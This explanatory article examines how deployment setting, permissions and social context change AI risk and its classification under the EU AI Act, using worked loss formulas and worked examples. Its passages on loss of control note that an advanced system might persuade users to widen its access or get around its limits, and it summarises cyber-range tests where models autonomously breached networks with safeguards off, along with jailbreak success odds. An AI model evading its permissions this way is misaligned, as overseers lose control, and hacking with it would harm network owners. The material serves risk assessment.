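# How deployment and social setting change the systemic risk and legal classification of AI

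## Basic terms and the two ways EU law classifies AI

A large language model is a program that developers train on very large amounts of text until it can answer questions, summarise documents and follow instructions in ordinary language. Businesses can build the same model into very different products. Suppose a small firm uses a model to draft emails, a recruitment agency uses it to rank job applicants, and an electricity grid operator uses it to advise the control-room staff who balance supply and demand. A badly drafted email wastes a few minutes of someone's time. A bad ranking can keep a qualified person out of work, and that person may never find out why. Bad advice in the control room could contribute to a blackout.

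Regulators can apply rules to an AI model as a whole or to each of its uses. Classifying only the model would put the email firm under the same rules as the grid company, which would be too strict for one or too lax for the other. Classifying each use separately would fit the likely harm better, but a flaw in the model would appear in all three products at once, and in uses that nobody had listed.

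The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose AI models by their capabilities, according to *AI Act* (2025), a short guide from the European Parliament's research service. The preamble to the law itself, the *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), gives a reason for looking at more than the technology: whether AI causes harm depends on its "specific application, use, and level of technological development".

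### Capability, model, system and deployment

A capability is what a model can do when someone tests it, regardless of the user or purpose. The model in the example can sort documents by how well they match a description. That capability is the same whether the documents are emails, CVs or fault reports from substations.

An AI model is the trained component of an AI system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, for the neural networks behind current AI, a model consists of an architecture (the arrangement of the calculations) and parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). An AI system is the working product around the model, with an interface and often with tools and safeguards. The Act's preamble makes the same distinction. Under Recital 97, models are essential components of systems but need further parts, such as a user interface, to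 become systems (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 97*).

Article 3 of the Act, available in full on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that can influence its surroundings. This definition excludes software that only executes rules written by people, so a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by years of experience is probably not an AI system. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that companies can build into many different products.

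Deployment means putting a product to use in a particular setting. The deployment environment includes the application, users, permissions, safeguards and surrounding institutions. A power-grid adviser that can only display text has a different environment from one that can open circuit breakers, even if both run on the same model. A model's affordances are the tools, permissions and developer's release conditions that determine what it can act on. The broader socio-economic setting consists of the wealth, institutions, languages, labour market and social protections of the place where people use the system.

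The law also defines roles for the people responsible. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. In the recruitment case, the company that trained the language model is the provider of the model, the software firm that turned it into a ranking product is the provider of the system, and the agency that ranks applicants is the deployer. One organisation can hold several roles. For example, a grid company that builds its own adviser on a licensed model is both provider and deployer of that system. The job applicants have no role in this scheme, although the preamble states that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

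### Why the line between model and system is disputed

Article 3 defines "AI system" and "general-purpose AI model" but not "AI model" alone. This gap is common. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers and searched government, standards and policy documents by hand, and found 83 definitions of AI systems and related terms but 43 of models. Most of the official definitions derive from texts of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, which has changed its own definition of a model. In 2022 it described a model as a representation of a system's surroundings, but by 2024 it described a model as a core component that makes inferences.

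The older description dates from when a model predicted what would happen and another part of the software chose what to do. A modern language model often does both. Much of what engineers once placed in "the rest of the system" is now inside the model, so the boundary between them is harder to identify.

The distinction between a model and a system matters because a company that alters a model may take on some of the duties of a model provider. Suppose the software firm gives the language model standing instructions on how to judge CVs, connects it to a database, filters its answers and retrains it on past hiring decisions. If a model is only architecture and parameters, the instructions, database and filter belong to the system, and only the retraining changes the model. A regulator with a looser definition could classify these changes differently.

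Courts and regulators have already faced versions of this problem. In China, a court convicted the developers of the chat application AlienChat of producing obscene material. It held them at fault, rather than the maker of the underlying model, because it found that parts of the application had elicited the model's behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over the personal data that OpenAI had used to train the model behind it. The service returned after OpenAI added disclosures, but these did not change the model, which may still have contained the data. Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, argued that its algorithm was a neutral component separate from its database of facial data. Sun and colleagues concede that differences between privacy laws explain most of what happened to Clearview in different countries, so the case is weaker evidence than AlienChat,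 where the distinction between model and application directly affected who was at fault.

### Risk, and systemic risk in Article 3(65)

The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but gives no formula for combining them. It therefore doesn't settle how to compare mistakes in drafted emails, which may be frequent and mild, with dangerous advice to a grid operator, which may be rare and do great harm.

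Neither quantity can be determined from the model alone. Two other terms, exposure and vulnerability, help describe what else affects them. Exposure is how many people, decisions or organisations a failure or misuse can reach. A ranking error that affects ten thousand applicants has more exposure than one that affects ten. Vulnerability is how badly a failure or misuse harms those it reaches, given their ability to notice, resist and recover from it. A wrongful rejection does more harm to an applicant who has no savings and no way to appeal.

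Systemic risk generally means a risk of harm to a whole society, economy or network. In finance, for example, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to others. The Act's definition, in Article 3(65), is much narrower. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed other parts of Article 3 but not this definition.

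The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown, so a capability that meets the standard one year may fall short the next as the technology advances. The phrase also excludes narrow models. If hundreds of companies relied on a cheap, mediocre model and it failed them all on the same day, most people would call that systemic, but it would be hard to fit within this definition. How strictly to read "specific to" is debatable, since many risks of advanced models exist in a milder form with weaker ones.

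The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", meaning the EU's single market, so serious harm that stayed entirely outside Europe would not clearly qualify.

The definition then gives two alternative grounds for that impact. The first is "due to their reach", meaning how widely the models are used. Reach is usually counted in end-users or business users, though Article 3 does not define the word. The second is "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, society in general, or public health, safety or security. Regulators need not wait for an accident, because foreseeable effects are enough. Since either ground is sufficient, a model's reach can matter before anyone has identified a particular injury.

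Finally, either the risk or its negative effects must be something "that can be propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the model's developer through the firms that build products on the model to the organisations that use those products. A flaw that passes from one language model into the email, recruitment and grid products would spread along this chain. The words "can be" mean that spread need only be possible. It is less clear from the grammar whether the risk or its negative effects must be able to spread, but in practice the two will often spread together.

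### Two routes through the Act

The classification of AI systems starts from how they are used. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices at the unacceptable level, including social scoring. High-risk systems are allowed but must meet extensive requirements, limited-risk systems must meet transparency rules, and most others face no special requirements.

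EU law classifies the three products differently. The email assistant is outside the high-risk class, though its provider may have to mark text as AI-generated. The Commission gives software that sorts CVs for recruitment as an example of high-risk AI. The grid adviser could be inside or outside the class because, as the Austrian communications regulator RTR explains, a system used in electricity supply is high-risk only if it serves as a safety component.

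For general-purpose models, classification starts with the model itself. All providers of these models have some duties, mainly to document the model and inform the companies that build on it. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk. A model is classified as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Both classifications can change, because the Commission can adjust the computing threshold and must review the list of high-risk uses every year.

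One product can fall under both routes. A developer that sells a recruitment tool based on its own language model has separate duties for the model and the tool. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now supervises both the model and the system if the same company or group develops them. There are exceptions, including critical infrastructure, so national authorities would still supervise a high-risk grid adviser even if the model's developer had built it. They would also supervise an independent recruitment agency that used the developer's tool.

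### The timetable since July 2026

The Act takes effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus changed the dates for high-risk systems. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council, which represents the member states, took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk rules were due to apply. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* includes the new dates.

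| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy rules and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency; enforcement starts, including for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; deadline for generative systems already on sale before August 2026 to mark their output |
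| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, such as recruitment and safety components in electricity supply |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and a year for regulated products. Legislators justified it by saying that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up their authorities. According to the European Parliament's guide, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

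In December 2026, the language model's provider already has duties that the Commission can enforce, but the recruitment tool's provider does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements. Data protection and employment law still apply to the recruitment tool, as they would to any other.

Under a transitional rule that the European Union revised in 2026, a high-risk system already on the market when those requirements begin to apply must meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. It is uncertain how much this will help a firm whose product depends on a frequently updated language model, since an update might count as a significant change. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed significantly.

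## How the same capability produces different levels of risk

The probability and severity of harm from an AI system depend on the chain of events that leads from the model's behaviour to someone being harmed. Suppose the language model inside the recruitment tool misreads a CV. If the tool only adds a note to the file and a recruiter still reads every CV, the applicant probably loses nothing. If the tool sends rejections by itself and nobody at the agency reviews them, the applicant can miss out on a job because of the same mistake.

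### From a model's error to someone's loss

For a large number of similar tasks, a simple formula connects the steps in this chain:

Expected loss = N × p × a × (1 − d) × L

- N is the number of tasks, which stands for exposure.
- p is the chance that the model fails in any one task, or that someone succeeds in misusing it.
- a is the share of those failures that the system's permissions allow to take effect.
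- d is the share of the remaining failures that people detect and put right before they do lasting damage.
- L is the average loss from each failure that nobody puts right. It reflects the vulnerability of the people or organisations affected.

Because the terms multiply, one low value can keep the loss small even when the others are large. A recruitment tool that can draft rejections but not send them has a low *a*, as long as the recruiters read the drafts.

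Technical standards often use the word "vulnerability" differently. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026), which proposes a formal vocabulary for AI risks, adapts a definition from the standards body ISO. Under this definition, a vulnerability is a property of something, such as an AI system, that makes it susceptible to a source of risk. A security hole in the recruitment software would count. The formula above instead refers to the applicant's vulnerability, such as having no savings.

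A capability test measures only *p*, which may change outside the tested tasks and conditions. For example, a model that misreads 1% of clean, typed files may misread a larger share of files that are handwritten or twenty years old. The other four terms come from the deployment environment and the socio-economic setting.

In *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses*, Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues at IBM (2025) make a similar point about benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. A fairly low rate of false summaries may be acceptable to someone who wants the gist of a film review, but it could be a serious problem for someone summarising a legal contract. Benchmarks usually give the same score in both cases because they don't account for how the model is used. Lists of AI risks cover many possible harms but offer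 little help in deciding which ones apply to a particular product.

The proposed solution is to assess the parts of a product separately, including the model, the instructions it receives, the specific use and the surrounding circumstances. A company could then keep its findings about a model and reassess only the use and circumstances when it builds a new product. This assumes that findings about a model carry over between products, which is more plausible for a general tendency to invent facts than for an exact error rate.

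### Drafting letters and deciding benefits

In this hypothetical example, a government uses one model for two jobs, with a 1% error rate in each. Civil servants use it to draft 1,000,000 routine letters. They catch 99% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs €50 to fix. The benefits agency uses the model to decide 100,000 claims. Staff and claimants catch only 40% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs a claimant €3,000. For simplicity, every uncaught error takes effect, so *a* is 1.

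| | Drafting | Benefit decisions | Benefit decisions with a good appeals office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (N) | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Error rate (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Errors | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share caught (d) | 99% | 40% | 90% |
| Errors that remain | 100 | 600 | 100 |
| Loss from each (L) | €50 | €3,000 | €3,000 |
| Total loss | €5,000 | €1.8 million | €300,000 |

The benefits agency uses the model a tenth as often, but its errors do 360 times as much damage. The damage per task averages half a cent for a letter and €18 for a claim, a 3,600-fold difference. A test of the model would not show this difference, which arises because an error in a claim is 60 times as likely to go uncaught and each uncaught error costs 60 times as much.

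A good appeals office cuts the loss from €1.8 million to €300,000 without any change to the model. To achieve the same reduction by improving the model alone, the developer would have to lower the error rate from 1% to about 0.17%. Whether the appeals office is cheaper depends on its running costs, which are not included in the example.

The agency could also limit the system's permissions so that it only recommends decisions and an official must sign each one. If the officials stop half of the errors, *a* falls to 0.5 and the loss without the appeals office falls to €900,000. This only works if the officials examine the claims. If they have forty seconds for each one, they will probably sign whatever the system recommends, and *a* will be close to 1 again.

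This last case shows a weakness in the formula, which treats its terms as independent. People who have seen a system get 99 claims out of 100 right may stop checking, so a more accurate model can lead to a lower *d*. Many errors can also occur at once, for instance after a faulty update, and overwhelm an appeals office that could have handled them one at a time.

The formula also gives only an average, so it assigns the same €1.8 million to 600 separate losses of €3,000 and to a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1.8 billion disaster, although few governments would consider these equally bad. Some of the harm also has no obvious price. A claimant who wrongly loses a disability benefit may also lose a home or the ability to live independently.

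### Risk scenarios adapted from climate science

While the AI Act was still in draft, Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024) argued in *AI Risk Assessment* that it sorted systems mainly by broad area of application, so its rules could be too strict or too lax for a particular system in a particular place. They proposed that regulators and companies assess realistic scenarios instead, using a method that doesn't require putting a price on every harm.

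The method comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. The IPCC explains disaster risk through hazard, exposure and vulnerability. In a flood, the hazard is the rising water, the exposure is the people and buildings within its reach, and the vulnerability includes poverty and missing flood defences. Climate researchers later added a fourth factor, response, meaning the measures already in place to reduce the risk.

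Novelli and colleagues break each of these four determinants into smaller causes, which they call drivers. Drivers can add to each other. They can also compound, as when unrepresentative data makes a badly fitted model worse, or cascade, as when an opaque model becomes unpredictable and then hard to manage. Risks from outside AI can interact with these drivers. If a diagnostic system often misses skin cancer in some patients and the law on medical liability is out of date, the patients it misdiagnoses may also have trouble getting compensation.

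Their main example is a system that predicts whether a criminal defendant will offend again:

- The hazards include old or incomplete training data and a model whose workings nobody can inspect. Together they can cause the system to overestimate the risk for certain groups without anyone noticing.
- The exposure covers the defendants and also legal principles, such as equality and the right to a defence. This is broader than a count of people or decisions.
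- The vulnerability includes poverty and ethnicity, especially in combination, and also judges and lawyers who know too little about data to question a score.
- The response includes rules on data quality and human oversight. One possible rule would prevent the system from using postcodes, which can reveal a person's ethnic or social background.

An assessor then estimates likelihood from the hazards and the response, and severity from the hazards, exposure and vulnerability. A follow-up paper, *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025), uses the same division. In the benefits example, the appeals office is part of the response, and a claimant's lack of savings is part of the vulnerability.

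A grid with five levels of severity and five bands of likelihood converts the two estimates into a risk category. For a "serious" harm, the risk is minimal if the likelihood is below 20%, high between 20% and 60%, and unacceptable above 60%.

The grid is much too crude for a system that could cause a blackout. Its lowest likelihood band includes both a one-in-six chance and a one-in-a-million chance, and even a "major" harm in that band counts only as a limited risk. The risk level also depends on which event the likelihood refers to. In the benefits example without the good appeals office, a given claimant has a 0.6% chance of suffering an uncorrected error, but the chance that at least one claimant in 100,000 does is practically 100%. If such an error is a serious harm, the risk is minimal under the first figure and unacceptable under the second. Novelli and colleagues acknowledge that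 other people might fill in some cells of the grid differently.

The method has another step, which checks whether the category is proportionate. It adapts a formula by the legal theorist Robert Alexy for weighing one legal principle against another:

Weight = (I × Wx) / (C × Wy)

Here, I is how much the legal restrictions interfere with a value that the AI system serves, and Wx is the general importance of that value. C is how important it is to protect a competing value in this scenario, and Wy is that value's general importance. Novelli and colleagues suggest that a result between 1 and 4 is proportionate. Outside that range, the restrictions are too harsh or too weak and the category should change.

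For the reoffending system, they assume that the grid has produced the category "unacceptable". Public safety, which the system serves, has a weight of 4, and their scale gives a ban an interference score of 16. The competing principle, that courts should punish people only for what they are guilty of, scores 4 for general importance and 4 for importance in this case. Dividing 4 × 16 by 4 × 4 gives 4, so the ban is just within the acceptable range. If either of the competing principle's scores were 2, the result would be 8 and the ban would be disproportionate.

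The result can therefore depend on whether someone scores a principle as 2 or 4, and no measurement could settle which score is right. According to the paper, nobody can fix compulsory values for fundamental rights in advance, and the numbers are mainly meant to make the reasoning clear. That seems the best way to use them, because a regulator who has to write down a score can be asked to defend it.

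Novelli and colleagues think classifying by scenario is least practicable when regulators must reclassify every system, since this would complicate procedures and might produce different results in different member states. They consider it more promising for companies that want to show that their own system poses little risk, or that need a structure for managing its risks internally. They also argue that scenarios are the only way to classify general-purpose AI in any detail, because nobody can list all of its purposes beforehand.

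### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from Apollo Research, focuses on conditions outside the model because a scenario can be difficult to assess when nobody knows what the model can do. Loss of control generally means that people can no longer effectively direct or stop an AI system. Researchers disagree about which capabilities a system would need for that to happen and how advanced they would have to be, but a company can already decide what its systems may access before that disagreement is settled.

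The report separates three conditions. The first, deployment context, is the combination of a use and the environment where it takes place. An AI system that transcribes old documents for an army and one that helps the army select targets share an environment, but only the second is in what Stix and colleagues call a high-stakes context. In such contexts, a malfunction is likely to have severe effects and, because of complexity or a lack of time, to spread before anyone can stop it. Their examples include critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research.

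Affordances are the resources and opportunities that let a system affect the world, such as an email account, internet access or the ability to run code. Permissions are what the system may do with them. For example, a system with access to a social media site may have permission to read posts but not to publish them. The term "affordances" usually includes permissions, but separating them is useful because many tools are hard to remove and easy to restrict.

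Under this scheme, the power-grid adviser's deployment context is high-stakes whatever else the company does. But if the adviser's job is to explain fault reports, it doesn't need a connection to the circuit breakers, and it may need to read the maintenance database but not change it. Stix and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access its task requires, which is an old rule in computer security. They also recommend tracing how a failure could spread to connected systems. For a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, they would reject deployment regardless of the benefits or safeguards.

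Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) give similar advice from a different starting point in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. The researchers, from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, designed a framework for AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. They define a capability as an action a system can take with its tools, such as making a payment or issuing a statement on an organisation's behalf. Two products built on the same model can therefore have different capabilities, whereas under the more common definition they have the same capability but different permissions.

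The controls matter more than the choice of words. Khoo and colleagues want access limits for each agent so that one compromised or malfunctioning agent can do only limited damage. These limits lower *a* in the formula, and can also lower *N* by reducing the number of files or accounts the agent can reach. The researchers expect considerable risk to remain even after an organisation adopts several controls.

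Stix and colleagues doubt that restrictions will hold in the long run. A system with fewer permissions is less useful, so a company will be under pressure to grant more if its competitors do. A sufficiently advanced system might also persuade its users to give it more access, or find a way around the limits. If so, *a* would partly depend on the model's capability, and the deployer would have less control over it than the formula implies.

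### What tests in different environments have found

The ideal evidence would come from an experiment that kept the model fixed and changed one condition at a time, such as its permissions or the people checking its work. Recent tests of AI models' hacking abilities come fairly close, since some set one model against several targets. Testers often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without harming anyone.

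In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported its tests of an Anthropic model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In 3 of 10 attempts, the model completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated small, weakly defended company network. The institute estimated that this would take a human expert 20 hours. The model failed to complete an attack on a simulated industrial control system, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the failure reveals little about its skill with industrial equipment.

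In the institute's tests, a later version of the model completed the company range in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial range in 3 of 10, according to Yellow's news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the difference in success rates could be due to chance.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* includes tests on real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none of the hardest, called "elite". A single success rate for this model would be incomplete without the targets it applied to. The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so human judgements of difficulty are an imperfect guide to how well a model will do.

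The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) described the strongest result so far. Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, has better security than the company network from April, and its designers didn't deliberately leave a way in. Both models broke into it in every completed run without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

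The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. In terms of the formula, the institute measured *p* with an unusually high *a* and a *d* of zero. This is a sensible test because safeguards can fail, and the institute needs to know what a model could do if they did. But the result doesn't measure the chance that a member of the public could use the product to break into a well-defended company.

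A test can also underestimate the danger. In its April report, the institute expected the model to do better with more computing power than the test allowed. A determined attacker can also try many times. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one success. In response to the December result, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). That advice is reasonable even though the test had no defenders, because many organisations have nobody watching their networks at night.

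The public product has safeguards, which OpenAI makes stricter for accounts it considers higher risk, so the model may answer a request from one customer and refuse the same request from another. In OpenAI's test of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of the forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but if each try had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of getting through at least once. The safeguards therefore work much better if OpenAI notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

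None of these tests measured what happens to the victims. The evidence for that part of the formula is mostly expert opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, collected separate ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each of 24 AI risks. Such ratings can help a regulator decide where to look first, but they can't replace data on actual losses.

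### Is safety a property of a model?

If risk depends so much on the environment, it may be a mistake to call a model itself safe or unsafe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety can't be answered without a specified context. They focus mainly on misuse.

A good example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to open a document. The malicious part is the document, which the model has no access to. A model that refused to write any email that could be used for phishing would also have to refuse ordinary business emails. Disinformation poses the same problem, since a propagandist can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards.

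Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model. Email providers can scan for dangerous links whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Companies that host models can review a whole account's activity, which contains far more evidence of intent than a single request. Because any model can be misused, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that testers should attack models mainly to get early warning of what criminals will soon be able to do.

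They also want regulators to consider marginal risk, the additional risk compared with what people could already do without the model. This can change the assessment of the benefits system. If human officials wrongly decided 2% of claims, and staff and claimants caught the same share of errors (40%), the loss would be €3.6 million. The model causes a loss of €1.8 million, so using it would halve the damage.

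Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge several limits to the argument. Some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to produce them. They first included intimate images of adults made without consent, but a reader pointed out that a model cannot detect whether the person consented. Many developers block all nude images anyway, which inconveniences far fewer people than blocking all emails to prevent phishing would.

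They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. The benefits example supports this, because if the developer halves the error rate, the expected loss also halves, provided that people keep checking. So the claim that safety isn't a property of the model can't mean that the model makes no difference. An undated blog essay, *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, goes further and imagines a system that can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog", so it hardly matters how capable the model is. But restricting the output makes only that one system safe, and someone else may connect the same model to a bank.

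Cullen O'Keefe replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. This is a fair correction, although Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that work on models is not useless.

Some capabilities may be dangerous in almost any setting where nobody can confine access to them. If anyone can obtain a model that breaks into well-defended networks, one criminal group can use it for attacks even if most people use it to write emails. OpenAI already has a threshold of this kind, based on what a model can do regardless of who its customers are. It rates a model's cyber capability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without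 human help.

*Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) calls for hard limits on what people can make a model do, even when they try to defeat its safeguards. It proposes combining controls on the training data, changes to the model and filters around the finished product, because each fails in a different way. According to the paper, much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses, and a model may be able to combine permitted abilities into a forbidden one.

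The ambitious reply is more convincing for some capabilities than for others. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that information is only a small part of what a bioterrorist needs. The person must also obtain materials and do difficult laboratory work, which the model cannot do for them. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, so a model with the right access may be able to carry out every step. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor considered the marginal risk from openly released models in finding software flaws to be low. The December 2026 result concerns models tested with their safeguards off and does not measure marginal risk, but that judgement now needs to be reassessed. The result is also the sort of early warning that they wanted testers to provide.

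The risk from these stronger models still depends on context. A security team and a criminal may both ask a model to find flaws in the same program, and the model may have no way to tell them apart. Refusing both would deprive the defenders of a valuable tool, but O'Keefe argued in another post that widespread access can increase risk even when a technology helps defenders more than attackers. A hospital that takes months to install security updates gains little from learning about a flaw that an attacker can exploit within hours.

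The disagreement is largely about who controls the other factors in the formula. The benefits agency can do a lot to improve safety without changing the model, because it chooses the system's permissions, employs the people who check its decisions and can fund an appeals office. An attacker with unrestricted access chooses the target, grants the model every permission available and tries to avoid detection. The potential victims can improve their defences, but the developer can reduce the danger only by limiting what the model can do or who gets access to it. A developer that publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download permanently gives up most of its control over access, so before release it has to judge the capability by what the worst likely user could do with it.

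## How intended purpose changes a system's legal class in the EU

In EU law, an AI system's class depends mainly on the use its provider intends. Under Article 3(12) of the AI Act, this intended purpose includes the specific context and conditions of use. The provider specifies it in instructions, sales materials, other statements and technical documents.

To classify a system, a provider works through five questions in order:

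1. Is it an AI system within the scope of the Act?
2. Does Article 5 ban the practice?
3. Is it a safety component of a regulated product, or such a product itself?
4. Does Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, include its use?
5. If so, does one of the exceptions in Article 6(3) apply?

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

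Much of the detail on these questions comes from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide by the software vendor Secure Privacy, national authorities will start from the Commission's reading, so a company that departs from it will need to document its reasons.

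### Scope and banned practices

Whether the EU AI Act applies depends mostly on how the software works, because Article 3(1) covers only systems that infer their outputs. Purpose matters in one important case, because Article 2(3) excludes systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Most of the bans in Article 5 combine a technique with a purpose or a setting, and some also require a judgement about harm. For example, Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit the vulnerabilities of a person or group, but only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that a company must assess how probable the harm is in its own case to apply this ban. Fines for banned practices reach €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, according to the Future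 of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

The two newest bans, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who have not consented, depend less on the provider's intentions. The European Union made it illegal to sell a system intended to generate such material. It also made it illegal to sell a system whose design makes such material a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider that advertises an image generator for editing holiday photos can therefore break the law without intending it to produce intimate images.

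For deployers, the ban still depends on purpose. A designer who uses the same badly protected generator to make landscapes does nothing illegal. This division makes sense because the provider, unlike the designer, can add filters.

### Regulated products and the uses in Annex III

Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it meets two conditions, listed in full on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. First, the system must be a safety component of a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, or be such a product itself. Second, those laws must require the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment, in which an outside body checks that it meets the rules. Many medical devices need such an assessment.

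In July 2026 the European Union narrowed the term "safety component". A component now has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. Under the new Article 6(1a), systems used only for purposes unrelated to safety, such as convenience, efficiency or performance optimisation, do not count as safety components. Under Article 6(1b), however, a system still counts if its failure would endanger health and safety. A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk class by calling a product an optimiser if its failure could hurt people.

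The amendments also removed machinery from the ordinary procedure. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements for AI to the EU's separate machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Annex III covers stand-alone systems in eight areas:

- biometrics, meaning the analysis of bodily or behavioural characteristics
- critical infrastructure
- education and vocational training
- employment
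- essential private and public services
- law enforcement
- migration, asylum and border control
- justice and democratic processes

A system isn't high-risk merely because someone uses it in one of these areas. Each area has a closed list of uses, and a company can ignore any use not on it. Only the Commission can add to these lists, under the conditions in Article 7.

Small differences in purpose can change a system's legal class. In one of the European Commission's examples, a border gate compares a traveller's face with their passport photo. This only verifies identity, so the system is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it becomes a remote biometric identification system, which is high-risk. The capability is nearly the same in both cases, but in the second the state is using it to search for people instead of to check a document.

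A system's legal class can also depend on who its user is acting for. An accounting firm that uses software to meet its legal duty to detect money laundering acts on its own behalf, so the system is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading. If the police had delegated the task to the firm, the firm would be acting on their behalf and the system could be covered.

The power-grid adviser is harder to classify. Under the European Commission's draft, a system in critical infrastructure is a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, for example by triggering a safe stop. Systems that only inform or optimise are excluded, so an adviser that explains fault reports would be outside the class. The operator must also be one that its member state has officially identified as critical. Even a system that opened circuit breakers in an emergency would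 therefore be outside the class at a small operator that the state had not identified.

But the draft predates Article 6(1b). If a wrong explanation of a fault could endanger repair workers, the adviser might now count as a safety component even though it only displays text. The final guidelines will have to clarify how far "would endanger" extends when the advice causes harm only if a person acts on it.

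### The four exceptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system with a listed use from the high-risk class if the system fits one of four descriptions. The examples below follow the European Commission's draft.

| Exception | Likely to qualify | Unlikely to qualify |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The system performs a narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
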